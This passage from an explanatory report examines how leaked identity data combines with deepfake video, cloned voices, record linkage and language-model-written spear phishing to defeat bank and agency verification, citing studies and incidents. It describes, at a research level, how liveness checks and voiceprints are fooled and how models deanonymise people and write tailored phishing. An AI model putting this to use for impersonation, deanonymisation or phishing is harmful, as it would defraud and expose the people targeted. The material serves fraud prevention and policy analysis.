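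All five suppliers that offered a silent-film check accepted more than 40 per cent of the fakes from the most successful method, and one accepted more than 90 per cent. Asking people to speak random digits or perform random actions hardly improved on this. One supplier advertised a check that lip movements matched the spoken digits, but it accepted a film in which the lips didn't move. Another accepted up to 80 per cent of fakes that performed the requested actions. Only two of the six suppliers looked specifically for deepfakes.

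The checks also rejected many genuine videos. One supplier passed 25 per cent of the genuine silent videos the researchers submitted, and three others passed between 62 and 72 per cent. The strictest supplier's deepfake test passed about 60 per cent of the fakes made with one method, but only 37 per cent of genuine videos. The genuine videos came from a research collection rather than the suppliers' own apps, which may explain some of the rejections.

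The suppliers confirmed the findings and one started a deepfake detection project, so these numbers are too old to judge a product on sale in 2026. Deepfake generators have also improved since then. Li and colleagues also mention tax scammers who had already got past a government-run face check with freely available deepfake software and used the access to forge invoices worth $76.2 million.

A better argument for random movements is that they make the generator's mistakes easier to see. A face swap that looks convincing from the front may flicker or slip when the head turns. Firc and colleagues, at Brno University of Technology, tested this with two current face-swap tools. Six volunteers took part in 108 live sessions, 36 as themselves and 72 as impostors with the faces of 24 different people. The impostors' video reached the system through a virtual camera. In each session, the volunteer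 held still for two seconds and then performed five to nine random actions.

The researchers used a passive detector that had never been trained on either tool's output, and compared its scores for the two parts of each session. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine session, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.878 while people held still and 0.988 while they moved.

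Turning or leaning the head, alone or with another action, gave the best detection scores against one tool, though the study was too small to be sure of the ranking. Smiling and other expressions made no clear difference. Covering part of the face with a hand made detection worse against the other tool, with an AUC of 0.840 compared with 0.910 for holding still. That tool has a feature that keeps objects in front of the face intact, which may explain this, but the researchers did not test the tool without it. Hand gestures worked well against older generators, so a bank that adopted them on that evidence might now be asking customers for a gesture that makes fraud harder to detect.

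Impostors also took longer to complete an action, with a median of 3.6 or 4.0 seconds depending on the tool, compared with 3.1 seconds for genuine users. Completion time alone is a weak signal, with an AUC of 0.732 over a session. Much of the delay comes from computation, which faster hardware may shorten.

The complete system, which also required users to finish every action in time, accepted 2 of the 72 attacks (2.8 per cent) and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1 per cent). With so few sessions, the true rate of accepted attacks could easily be anywhere from under 1 per cent to nearly 10 per cent. The sessions came from only six people of one broad ethnic group, and the researchers excluded sessions that timed out. The direction of the main result is convincing because it held when they left out each volunteer in turn, but the exact rates are too uncertain for a bank to plan around.

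### Evidence from the camera and the phone

Virtual cameras imitate real ones imperfectly. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues at the Kazakh company Verigram had a web page ask the user's camera to change its picture size and frame rate. A physical camera usually needs a moment to adjust its hardware, while a virtual one often responds faster or reports a change that hasn't happened. The researchers trained software on these responses from 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks, and its AUC was above 0.9. Because the method doesn't use the picture, a more realistic face doesn't help an impostor evade it.

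No single sign was reliable, because cameras, browsers and operating systems vary. The camera's name was little help, since the virtual camera couldn't be identified in about three-quarters of the attack sessions. Of the 234 sessions on Linux computers, 225 were attacks, so some of the software's success may come from recognising unusual computers. That would be unfair to honest Linux users and easy for an impostor to avoid. The software also works only against virtual cameras in a browser, and may miss an impostor who alters the video at a later point or on a modified phone.

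A phone's motion sensors can also help check that a selfie is live, because a person taking one moves the phone slightly. Rantahalvari and colleagues recorded motion-sensor data during 375 selfies by 30 people, all on the same model of phone, and trained software to recognise normal handling. They tested it with 35 simulated attacks: a phone lying on a table, a phone held in front of another screen, and genuine recordings with the moment of the selfie shifted by 1.5 to 3 seconds. The strictest method accepted 32 per cent of the attacks and rejected 2.4 per cent of genuine users. Another rejected no genuine users but accepted 44 per cent of the attacks.

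Both methods caught every phone on a table. That is useful against someone who runs many phones on racks, or who imitates phones on a computer without faking the motion. It does not stop an impostor who holds a real phone and replaces only its video, because the motion is genuine. The researchers acknowledge this, and they propose using motion only to prompt extra checks, never to overrule a failed face match.

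Every camera sensor has tiny flaws that leave the same faint pattern of noise, or fingerprint, in all its pictures. Mukherjee and Mohanty (2025), in *Addressing deepfake issue in selfie-banking through camera-based authentication*, suggest that a bank store this fingerprint when a customer registers and compare it at each login. In tests with a laptop, a webcam and a smartphone, deepfakes passed the researchers' own simple blink detector but failed the fingerprint test on all three cameras. The margin was thin on the laptop, where a deepfake made from a photo taken by the same laptop scored 45, just below the 50 that counts as a match. A real picture scored 102. Some of the photo's noise may have survived in the fake, which would be a problem for customers who post selfies taken with the phone they bank with.

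The larger difficulty is that the bank must already have the camera's fingerprint on file. When someone opens an account in Marta's name, there is no stored fingerprint, so the bank would register the impostor's camera as hers. When her phone fell into the lake, the stored fingerprint would not have matched her new phone's camera, and the bank would have needed some other way to verify her. If the bank has already registered her phone, the cryptographic key on it proves that she has it more reliably than the camera's fingerprint does.

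### Comparing the film with the registered picture

The bank already compares the video with Marta's portrait to match her face. Software by Amada and colleagues uses the same portrait to look for a deepfake. It measures how much the face in each frame differs from the portrait and from the face in the previous frame. A real face stays about equally close to the portrait throughout, while a generated one may shift back and forth between two identities for a few frames.

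The detector was trained on Korean videos and tested on other collections. On one of these, a set of celebrity deepfakes, it scored 21.5 percentage points higher than the method it was derived from. It held up better than its rivals on blurred pictures, although two older detectors were more accurate on unblurred ones. A bank may find this trade-off acceptable, since an impostor can deliberately use a bad camera.

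The method requires a genuine registered picture. If Marta's "card" is a generated image with a portrait the impostor chose, the software measures the distance from that portrait. A portrait from the chip of a passport or identity card avoids this problem, because the issuer has signed it. However, an impostor with a leaked official portrait could make a fake from the registered picture itself. The experiments took the reference picture from a different video of the same person, so the results don't show how well the method detects such a fake.

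### A million applicants

Suppose a bank receives a million applications in a year and 1,000 of them, one in a thousand, come from impostors whose deepfake or mask is good enough to match the victim's portrait. Only liveness detection stands in their way. Let *N* be the number of applicants, *a* the proportion who are impostors, *A* the attack acceptance rate and *B* the genuine rejection rate. Then

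frauds that pass = *N* × *a* × *A*

honest people turned away = *N* × (1 − *a*) × *B*

At its error rates, Idemia's system passes 33 of the 1,000 impostors (3.3 per cent) and stops the other 967. It also turns away 47,952 of the 999,000 honest applicants (4.8 per cent), so about one in fifty of the people it turns away is an impostor. The table repeats the calculation for Paravision's system and for the gesture test in Brno.

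| System | Attacks accepted | Genuine users rejected | Frauds that pass | Honest people turned away | Impostors among those turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision, passive | 1.7% | 0.5% (upper limit) | 17 | 4,995 | 16% |
| Idemia, active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 33 | 47,952 | 2% |
| Firc and colleagues, gestures | 2.8% | 11.1% | 28 | 110,889 | 0.9% |

The three systems let through similar numbers of impostors but differ greatly in how many honest people they reject. If the bank spends ten minutes reviewing each rejected case by hand, Idemia's system would create about 8,150 hours of work, nearly five full-time jobs. The reviewers would see one impostor for every fifty files, and people who rarely find anything tend to stop looking carefully.

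If there were only ten impostors among the million, the system would still reject about 48,000 honest people to stop nine or ten frauds. The share of impostors matters as much as the software's accuracy, but banks don't know it because they can count only the impostors they catch.

In Howard and colleagues' model, the typical passive system would turn away about 14,000 honest people if all the applicants were in office light, and about 54,000 if they were all in dim light.

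The number of frauds is more uncertain than the table suggests, because two of its rows are based on tests with photos, screens and masks. If the 1,000 impostors injected video instead and the system accepted 40 per cent of it, 400 would get in. The suppliers in the 2022 study accepted at least that share. The bank would still turn away the same number of honest people, so it would see no change in its complaints or rejection figures.

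Passing the check is still good evidence that an applicant is genuine, provided the software can detect the kind of attack used. With Paravision's rates, a pass multiplies the odds that an applicant is genuine by about 58. A pass on the document check with the 13.8 per cent error rate multiplies them by about seven, and a pass on the tax agency's questions by 1.4.

Most banks let a rejected applicant try again, which helps both honest applicants and impostors. If attempts were independent, an honest person with a 4.8 per cent chance of failing would fail three times in a row only about once in 9,000 applications, and an impostor with a 3.3 per cent chance of passing would get in within three attempts nearly 10 per cent of the time. Retries help both groups less than these figures suggest, because attempts aren't independent. An impostor whose fake has failed once will probably fail again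 until he changes something, and so will an honest applicant who fails because of an old phone.

Some groups fail more often than others. In the earlier DHS round, active systems made errors with 9 per cent of people aged 18 to 45 and 20 per cent of people aged 46 and over. Digital Government Hub summarises a study that tested five complete commercial services with 3,991 people. Two of the services treated demographic groups equally and two worked worse for some groups. Trying again won't help many of these applicants, so the bank has to offer another way in, such as a video call with an employee or a code sent by post, which an impostor can also request.

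## Cloned voices

Customers who keep failing a face check often end up phoning the bank, where an employee or a computer can identify them only by their voice and their answers to questions. Voice cloning uses a recording of a person to produce new speech in that person's voice. An impostor might play the cloned voice to the bank's software, which compares it with a stored sample, or to someone who knows the voice, such as the customer's mother.

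### From a recording to a voice

A typical cloning system has two parts. A speaker encoder turns a recording into a speaker embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers that describes how a person sounds regardless of the words they say. Two recordings of Marta Novak should produce similar lists. A speech generator then takes the embedding and a text, and speaks the text in a voice that matches the embedding. Engineers call this conditioning the generator on the embedding. The generator has already learnt from many speakers how voices differ, so it doesn't need retraining for Marta.

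Current systems need very little audio to clone a voice. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a system that needs three seconds, about the length of a voicemail greeting. The team, part of the Chinese company Alibaba, trained the system on more than five million hours of speech. A user can supply either an embedding, which is a numerical representation of the voice, or a recording with its transcript, which better preserves the speaker's rhythm and intonation. The smallest version starts producing audio about a tenth of a second after it receives text and generates speech roughly three times faster than natural speech, so it can keep up with a live conversation.

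The Qwen Team published its models for anyone to download. A company that sells voice cloning as a service can ask for proof of consent and keep records of what its customers generate, but these safeguards are hard to impose on someone running a downloaded model. *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a different system and warns that it could help people impersonate others or try to deceive speaker verification, the software that recognises customers by voice.

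### Software that recognises voices

Speaker verification does for voices what face matching does for portraits. At enrolment the bank computes an embedding *e*₁ from the customer's speech and stores it as a biometric template, often called a voiceprint. When someone calls, the software computes a second embedding, *e*₂, and measures how close the two are. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

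similarity(*e*₁, *e*₂) = (*e*₁ · *e*₂) / (|*e*₁| |*e*₂|)

The cosine similarity of two voice embeddings equals 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. The bank accepts the caller if the similarity is above a cut-off. Some systems ask for a set phrase, while others listen to ordinary conversation.

Researchers often report the accuracy of speaker-recognition software as an equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the cut-off where the software accepts strangers as often as it rejects genuine speakers. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) tested eleven published speech models, six of them built to tell speakers apart. Four of those six had EERs below 2 per cent, and another had an EER of 12 per cent.

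NIST's limit of one accidental match in 10,000 is 200 times stricter than even a 2 per cent rate, so a bank using such a model would have to raise the cut-off and turn away more genuine callers. NIST also requires a physical device alongside any biometric, which rules out a phone line that admits anyone with the right voice and account number. It prefers biometrics to be compared on the user's own device, because an attack on a central system can reach many more people, but telephone voiceprint services normally compare them centrally.

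An EER doesn't measure how well a system detects clones, because the strangers in the test speak in their own voices. Developers of cloning systems use speaker verification to grade their work. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) used three verification models to score how similar its clones were to the real speakers, and its system, which generates video with sound, beat five rivals. Developers who improve on this score also get better at passing speaker verification, at least by models like those three. Tang and Groh think that a bank's software would probably accept a clone as the customer, even some clones that people would hear as somebody else.

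### Detecting generated speech

The bank can therefore run a second test, called a countermeasure, that checks for signs of generated speech, and callers have to pass both tests. The countermeasure learns from real and generated recordings, much as liveness detection does for faces.

A public competition, ASVspoof, has compared countermeasures since 2015. The 2024 round tested them on recordings from generators that were not in the training data. The organisers' two baseline detectors had equal error rates of about 36 and 29 per cent. The best team restricted to the official training data reached about 9 per cent, and the best team allowed to use outside data and large pretrained speech models got below 3 per cent. Countermeasures can evidently handle some unfamiliar generators if trained on enough speech.

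Detectors have done much worse on fakes found in circulation than on benchmark tests. In 2022, Nicolas Müller and colleagues collected about 38 hours of real and faked speech by politicians and celebrities from the internet. Detectors that had done well on an earlier ASVspoof test did poorly on these recordings, with error rates up to ten times higher. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that people encountered online in 2024, the area under the curve of published audio detectors was 48 per cent lower than on earlier benchmarks, a drop that would leave a nearly perfect detector little better than guessing. Detectors retrained on the new material and commercial detectors did better, but neither matched human forensic analysts. Both generators and detectors have changed since then, so these figures are better evidence of how quickly a detector can go out of date than of how well one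 works today.

Cloned voices are harder to detect over the phone because telephone networks often drop the higher frequencies and compress the sound, which removes some of the detail that a countermeasure uses. The bank also can't inspect the caller's microphone. Asking the caller to read random digits stops only recordings, since a voice generator can speak any text it receives. As with face checks, false alarms are a burden. If a countermeasure wrongly flags 3 per cent of genuine callers, the bank must check 30,000 of every million in some other way.

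### Agencies and banks that enrolled voices

The British tax authority, HMRC, began collecting voiceprints in 2017 by asking callers to repeat a phrase about their voice being their password, and it enrolled about seven million people. In 2019 the data protection regulator found that HMRC had not obtained proper consent and ordered it to delete about five million of the voiceprints. This is the best-known case of an agency giving up voiceprints, but the regulator acted because of privacy rather than cloning, and HMRC kept the service for people who had consented.

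Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, and its tax office also enrolled callers. In March 2023 the *Guardian Australia* journalist Nick Evershed cloned his own voice from about four minutes of speech and used the clone, with his customer reference number, to get into his Centrelink account by phone. A few weeks earlier Joseph Cox, a journalist at Vice, had got past the voice check at Lloyds Bank in Britain with a clone of his voice and his date of birth. These two successes don't show how often such attempts work. But besides the voice, Centrelink asked for a reference number and Lloyds for a date of birth, which a leaked register contains for every citizen.

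A bank's voice check can fail even without AI. In 2017, a BBC reporter's non-identical twin got into the reporter's HSBC account on the eighth attempt by imitating his voice.

There is no public list of the banks that use voiceprints or have dropped them. In July 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint as authentication for moving money. He called this crazy because he thought AI had fully defeated voiceprint authentication.

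The voiceprints an institution keeps can also be stolen. A voiceprint is a list of numbers that describes a voice, and cloning systems start from a similar list, so a stolen voiceprint may be harmful. However, different programs compute different numbers, so one program's voiceprint may not work in another, and most thieves would find it easier to get a recording of the customer.

### What listeners notice

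*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports experiments with clones of 220 volunteers' voices, made with a commercial service. In one experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of short clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some of the voices might be generated. When a real clip was paired with a clone of the same person, the median listener answered "same" 83 per cent of the time. The median was 100 per cent for two real clips of one person and 11 per cent for two people with similar voices.

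Another 300 listeners heard single clips, knowing that some might be generated, and judged whether each was real. They correctly identified 67 per cent of the real voices and 61 per cent of the clones. Longer clips and unscripted speech made the task easier.

Tang and Groh ran a larger study, with 1,290 listeners and recordings of 100 American public figures. Each listener heard a real recording and then a second one, and said whether the speaker was the same.

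| Second recording | Listeners who answered "same" |
|---|---|
| Another part of the same recording | 91% |
| The same person in a different interview or podcast | 69% |
| A clone of the same person | 59% |
| A different person of the same sex, age bracket and dialect group | 26% |

Both the clones and the real recordings look less convincing in Tang and Groh's study than in the earlier one by Barrington and colleagues. Barrington and colleagues recorded each volunteer with the same web application, while Tang and Groh took recordings from different interviews and podcasts, where microphones, rooms and moods vary. In both studies, clones got roughly 85 per cent as many "same" answers as a second genuine recording did.

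A listener's recognition is therefore weak evidence against a clone. By Tang and Groh's figures, a listener's recognition of a voice multiplies the odds that the speaker is genuine by about 1.2 (69 divided by 59) if the alternative is a clone, and by 2.7 if the alternative is a stranger with a similar voice. Even the US tax agency's questions about personal facts multiplied the odds by 1.4.

The studies probably exaggerate how easily a clone would fool a relative. In Tang and Groh's study, listeners failed to identify the first speaker in 78 per cent of trials. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, which tested clones of people the listeners did not know, cautions that a partner or close friend may be harder to fool. On the other hand, a mother who seems to hear her daughter crying on a bad line is thinking about her daughter, not concentrating on the voice as listeners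 in an experiment do.

### What a register adds to a voice

Population registers rarely include voice recordings. A thief who wants to clone Marta's voice has to find a recording elsewhere, in a public video or on her voicemail, and could have done so before any leak. The leaked register helps him choose whom to call. The leaked Turkish file gave the first names of each person's parents, and the American background-check files listed relatives. A caller who knows Marta's address, identity number and mother's name can also answer some of the questions a suspicious relative or bank clerk might ask.

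These records don't always include a phone number. The Danish file held only names, addresses and identity numbers, so a caller would have to find the mother's phone number elsewhere, perhaps in another leak.

Listeners in both studies heard voices without an accompanying story, so the results can't show how much the leaked facts add to a clone. They do suggest that a clone makes an impostor more convincing. An impostor whose own voice happened to resemble Marta's might convince about a quarter of the people in Tang and Groh's experiment, while one using a clone would convince more than half.

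### The Mercor leak

Mercor, an American company that recruits experts to help train AI systems, uses AI software to interview applicants by video. In March 2026 it suffered a breach that may have exposed voices, faces and identity documents together. Accounts of what the stolen data contained differ widely.

The breach began with LiteLLM, a widely used open-source tool that connects applications to AI services. A hacking group called TeamPCP planted code in it to steal login credentials, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). Mercor was one of thousands of companies affected.

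Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected people, confirms that an intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded personal data. The sample letter that Massachusetts published leaves blank the list of each recipient's data, so it doesn't show whether the intruder took anyone's recordings. In a separate statement, Mercor (2026) said that only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, and that it had no evidence of fraudulent use. The State of Indiana's *DB Year to Date Report 7 2026* (2026), a list of breaches reported to the state's attorney general, puts the total number of people affected by the Mercor breach at 21,677.

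ClaimDepot's *Mercor Data Breach* (2026) describes a far larger claim by the attackers. On 30 March, the extortion group Lapsus$ posted on the messaging service Telegram, offering to sell four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code, databases, and customer and employee records. Mercor says that no employee data was affected, though Lapsus$ may have been counting contractors as employees. According to Nolan, the group also published samples, including two videos that appeared to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI. The videos are the best public evidence that interview recordings leaked, but they do not show how many.

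Court filings add detail but little independent evidence. ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* covers a complaint filed on 1 April that put the number of victims at more than 40,000. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by one of the law firms suing the company, summarises another complaint, which alleges that the intruders took recorded interviews, facial biometric data and background checks. Citing public reporting, that complaint lists 3 terabytes of video and identity documents, 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data, and 211 gigabytes of candidate records. The total of about four terabytes suggests that the breakdown came from the attackers. The Jerusalem Post cites a *Wall Street Journal* report of at least seven lawsuits. Mercor calls the allegations speculative, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach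 exposed client information*.

Commentary by companies that sell protection went further still. *4TB of voice samples were just stolen from 40,000 AI contractors*, published by the voice forensics seller Oravys, treats all the data the attackers took as voice recordings and gives the average recording as two to five minutes per person. Even at five minutes each, 40,000 people would produce 200,000 minutes of speech. Four terabytes would then allow 20 megabytes per minute, about twice the data rate of a music CD. The article also quotes fraud losses for all of 2026, which has not ended.

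The official total is much more reliable than the figure of 40,000, but it may not include everyone whose voice leaked. American breach laws generally require companies to notify people when data such as Social Security numbers is lost, but many do not cover ordinary voice recordings. A contractor whose only leaked data was an interview video might never have received a letter.

If the lawsuits are right about the contents, the leak would give a thief a person's voice, face and identity document, all linked to their name. The length of the recordings matters less, since three seconds of audio is enough to clone a voice. Contractors who have never appeared in a public video or podcast would be harmed most, because the interview may be the only recording of them that a stranger can get. Those with public recordings were already easy to clone, so for them the main harm would be the link to their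 documents.

### Calls from ministers and officials

Recordings of an official's voice are usually easy to find. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Barrington and colleagues recount that a political consultant paid a magician $150 to make the recording. The consultant was later fined $6 million.

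In February 2025, fraudsters phoned some of Italy's richest businesspeople, posing as the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and his staff. They said the government needed money to free kidnapped journalists and that the Bank of Italy would repay it. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million, which police later traced to the Netherlands and froze. Italian investigators suspected that the callers had used AI to imitate Crosetto's voice.

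The FBI warned in May 2025 that someone had been impersonating senior American officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages since April. The targets were largely current and former officials and people they knew, and the sender tried to move them to another platform to steal their logins. In December the bureau said that the impersonations were continuing and that some dated back to 2023.

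In June 2025, an impostor posing as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted at least five people on the messaging app Signal, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. The impostor left voicemails for at least two of them, according to a State Department cable. An official told the Associated Press that the attempts were unsuccessful and not very sophisticated. Voicemail suits someone using a cloned voice because the listener can't ask questions, and the listening studies suggest that short clips are harder to judge than long ones.

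Leaked registers seem to have played little part in these cases. The impostors could get the voices from speeches and interviews, but they lacked a way to reach people who would take a call from a minister. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2025 that senators, governors and business executives had received messages and calls from someone posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and that some had heard a voice like hers. The calls did not come from her number. Wiles told associates that someone had hacked the contacts in her personal phone.

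## Joining leaked records and tailoring deception

Whoever posed as Susie Wiles apparently had her contacts. A leaked population register lists far more people, but it often has no phone numbers and contains little about anyone's life. Fraudsters can fill those gaps from other leaks if they can tell which records describe the same person, a task statisticians call record linkage.

### Three records of one woman

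Suppose criminals hold three stolen files, each containing a record of Marta Novak. The details are invented.

| Field | Population register | Passport office accounts | Road agency payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity number | 447 190 2336 | – | 447 190 2336 |
| Name | Marta Novak | Marta Novak | M. Nowak |
| Birth date | 14 March 1988 | 14 March 1988 | – |
| Address | 12 Mill Lane | – | 7 Station Road |
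| Phone and email | – | Both | – |
| Other | Mother's name, Irena | Applied for a passport in 2025 | Speeding fine in June 2024, number plate |

Marta's identity number is enough to match her entry in the register to her file at the road agency. The agency misspelled her surname and has an address she left years ago, but nobody else has her number.

The passport office's file has no identity number, so the criminals have to rely on her name and birth date. Suppose the country has 1,000 living Marta Novaks, with birth dates spread evenly over 80 years, or about 29,200 days. The chance that one of the other 999 shares Marta's birth date is about 999/29,200, or 3 per cent. It would be higher if the name was popular in 1988. If the criminals' register covered only half the country, they might find one match but couldn't rule out a second in the other half. With a complete register, they can count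 the Marta Novaks born that day. If there is only one, the account is hers; otherwise, they know they need another detail.

The passport and road agency files share only a similar name, so joining them directly would be unreliable. The register connects them because it contains both the identity number and the birth date. A caller with all three files could ring Marta's mobile, claim to be from the road agency, mention the fine and the car, and read out her identity number. Ordinary database software can join millions of rows this way without AI.

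According to *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), matching is harder when there are more candidates and easier when the right person is more likely to be among them. A complete register has the most candidates, but it almost certainly includes the right person. Even in a very large pool, a few fields can be enough to identify someone. The paper cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, birth date and sex could single out 87 per cent of Americans. Real leaks are not quite complete. The Danish file, for instance, has nobody born in 1977.

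### Linking people by what they write

Much leaked material isn't arranged in columns. The American background-check files include interview notes, and many company breaches include emails and complaints. People used to have to read such material themselves or write a program for each kind of file. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes this expertise and manual work as a practical bottleneck, which language models ease. A model can read a letter in any widely used language and extract details such as the writer's employer, street and father's illness.

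Language models can also match records of the same person that share no identifier. Lermen and colleagues took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They removed the names and links from the Hacker News accounts and had language models look for each person among about 89,000 accounts. When set so that 99 per cent of their matches were right, the models found 45.1 per cent of the people. An older statistical method, adapted from an attack on anonymised Netflix ratings, found 0.1 per cent.

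In another test, Lermen and colleagues gave anonymised descriptions of 338 Hacker News users to a model with web access. The model named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. The researchers think a skilled investigator could have drawn the same inferences but would have needed hours.

These people had publicly linked their accounts, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous. The models did much worse at matching 9,781 Reddit users across film forums by their opinions of films, finding 2.8 per cent of them at the same 99 per cent setting. Everyone the researchers looked for was also in the pool. In the LinkedIn test, the models guessed wrongly for about 0.5 per cent of the people. If only one person in a hundred had been in the pool and the models had guessed wrongly as often, about half of their guesses would have been wrong.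 A complete register therefore helps a language model, as it helps a database program, because it includes the person being sought.

None of these tests used leaked government data. A criminal with two files that both contain Marta's identity number can match them without a model. The models would be more useful for linking her register entry to an online account where she discusses her job and friends under another name.

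Removing names from a document before publishing it also gives less protection than it used to. *AgentDoxx* (2026) cites research in which models identified people during ordinary analysis without being asked to. It adds that tests of text-anonymising software have considered only models working alone, not ones that can search the web.

### Emails written by people and by models

Phishing uses deceptive messages to obtain passwords, money or access. Spear phishing tailors the message to its recipient. It used to be labor-intensive because somebody had to research each victim.

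In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 101 people into four groups, emailed them, and counted how many clicked a link. The participants were recruited mostly around universities and had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. The click rates were 12 per cent for an ordinary scam email, 54 per cent for one written by human experts, 54 per cent for emails researched and written entirely by AI, and 56 per cent for AI emails that a person had improved. With about 25 people per group, a rate of 54 per cent is consistent with a true figure from about 35 to 70 per cent.

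A much larger experiment found lower click rates, and a human researcher clearly outperformed the AI. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. Local models searched the web for each email address, wrote a profile and composed a message. About 10 per cent of recipients clicked, compared with 3.7 per cent for a generic AI-written email and 4.1 per cent for a generic human-written one. A researcher who spent seven minutes on each of 100 recipients got 24 to click.

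The human's emails were better, but each click took about 29 minutes of an expert's time. The AI emails cost about $0.03 each, or $0.30 per click.

Neither experiment measured fraud, since a person who clicks may still refuse to enter a password. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, argues that the real effect is probably larger because the models were simple and the staff had been trained and warned. However, the university had set its spam filter to let the emails through.

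### Whether accurate details help

Comparing 10 per cent with about 4 per cent exaggerates the benefit of tailoring, because most recipients of the generic emails were people about whom the web search found nothing, and they clicked less than others on the same emails. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people with public information. The table gives the click rates by how much the search found.

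| Public information found | Tailored by AI | Generic, by AI | Generic, by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Most | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| None | – | 3.2% | 4.0% |

Among people with public information, the generic emails had an average click rate of about 6 per cent, and tailoring a little less than doubled it. Tailoring hardly helped for the people with the most public information. The generic figures in the first three rows are rough because they come from about 100 people each, but the fall in the tailored column is statistically solid. Czybik and colleagues found that the models reworded long profiles more freely, which risked losing or distorting details. People with long public profiles may also be warier of strangers' emails.

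Heiding and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. The human experts wrote one email for all their recipients, offering a research collaboration, and it did as well as AI emails based on each recipient's projects and colleagues.

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, varied the amount of detail directly. They asked 180 American workers about their jobs and had a model write eight phishing emails for each worker. They then asked the workers how convincing the emails were and what they would do. The workers knew that the emails were fake.

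Emails that mentioned only the workplace scored 56.6 out of 100, and 31.9 per cent of responses were to open the link. Adding the person's name and job title raised the score to 59.5, though the increase could be due to chance. Emails that also included the person's duties, a colleague and a shared project scored 64.3, and 43.0 per cent of responses were to open the link.

Wrong details made the emails less convincing. One worker rejected an email about lesson plans because the worker didn't write any, and others were suspicious of requests that would normally have come by phone or through the office chat system. A third of the comments about personal relevance described it as a reason for doubt.

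An older experiment, published in 2007, found a far larger effect for social ties. At Indiana University, 72 per cent of students entered their university password after an email that appeared to come from a friend, compared with 16 per cent when the sender was a stranger. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) cites that result. In its own study, people found AI emails based on the recipients' Instagram posts less suspicious than real phishing emails. But each AI email typically used only one or two true details and the model made up the rest, so fluent writing may explain much of the difference.

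Details about colleagues and friends therefore seem to help more than a name and a job title. A population register mostly contains basic facts such as names, while a hacked mailbox or the American background-check files contain many details about colleagues and friends. None of these experiments included an identity number in a message. A correct number might convince people more than a job title would, because they think only an official would know it.

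### What a conversation adds

A fraudster can answer a target's objections in a conversation, but not in a single email. Conversing with thousands of people used to take a call centre with staff who spoke their language. A language model can do it in writing, and by phone with a cloned voice.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is more relevant to fraud because people gave money. It makes it hard to argue that a human fraudster would have the advantage in conversation, though it doesn't show how well AI would do at fraud, where the victim may grow suspicious and call the bank.

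The experiment concerned persuasion rather than leaked data, so it can't show whether knowing someone's address or identity number would have helped the AI.

### Messages to the victims of a leak

After a leak, fraudsters can pose as the agency that lost the data, because victims expect a letter or email about the leak. In June 2015, the US government's computer emergency team warned of phishing emails that imitated notices about the stolen background-check records. The genuine notices came from a contractor's address and asked people to follow a link, so some staff mistook them for phishing. The Defense Department had the notices temporarily suspended.

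The French agency handled this better. According to Paganini, it told users they did not need to do anything. A message asking them to click a link to secure their account would contradict the real notice.

A fraudster may also quote a real identity number and demand money. In October 2020, patients of the Finnish psychotherapy company Vastaamo received emails that gave their names and identity numbers and demanded €200 in bitcoin to keep their therapy notes private. A court convicted the extortionist in 2024. In Australia, a 19-year-old used records leaked from the phone company Optus in 2022 to text 93 customers, demanding A$2,000 from each. Police said nobody paid. He had real data but no AI, and his failure suggests that true details don't make up for an implausible demand.

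A caller who reads out Marta's identity number is asking her to accept it as proof of his own identity. This is knowledge-based verification in reverse, and it fails for the same reason, because knowing a leaked number doesn't prove who someone is.

In France and Denmark, warnings of such fraud are much easier to find than documented cases. The shortage of documented cases is weak evidence that little fraud has happened, because victims usually can't tell where a caller got their birth date.

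Fraudsters can send fake notices about the Danish leak without having the leaked file. The leak covered most people in the country, so they could text any Danish phone number, say that the owner's CPR number had leaked, and usually be right. Some of the fraud that follows a leak may therefore exploit the publicity rather than the data.

### The Fideuram transfers

Fideuram is the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's largest bank. In February 2026 it sent €95 million to fraudsters in three days. The newspaper *Corriere della Sera* first reported the transfers on 25 September.

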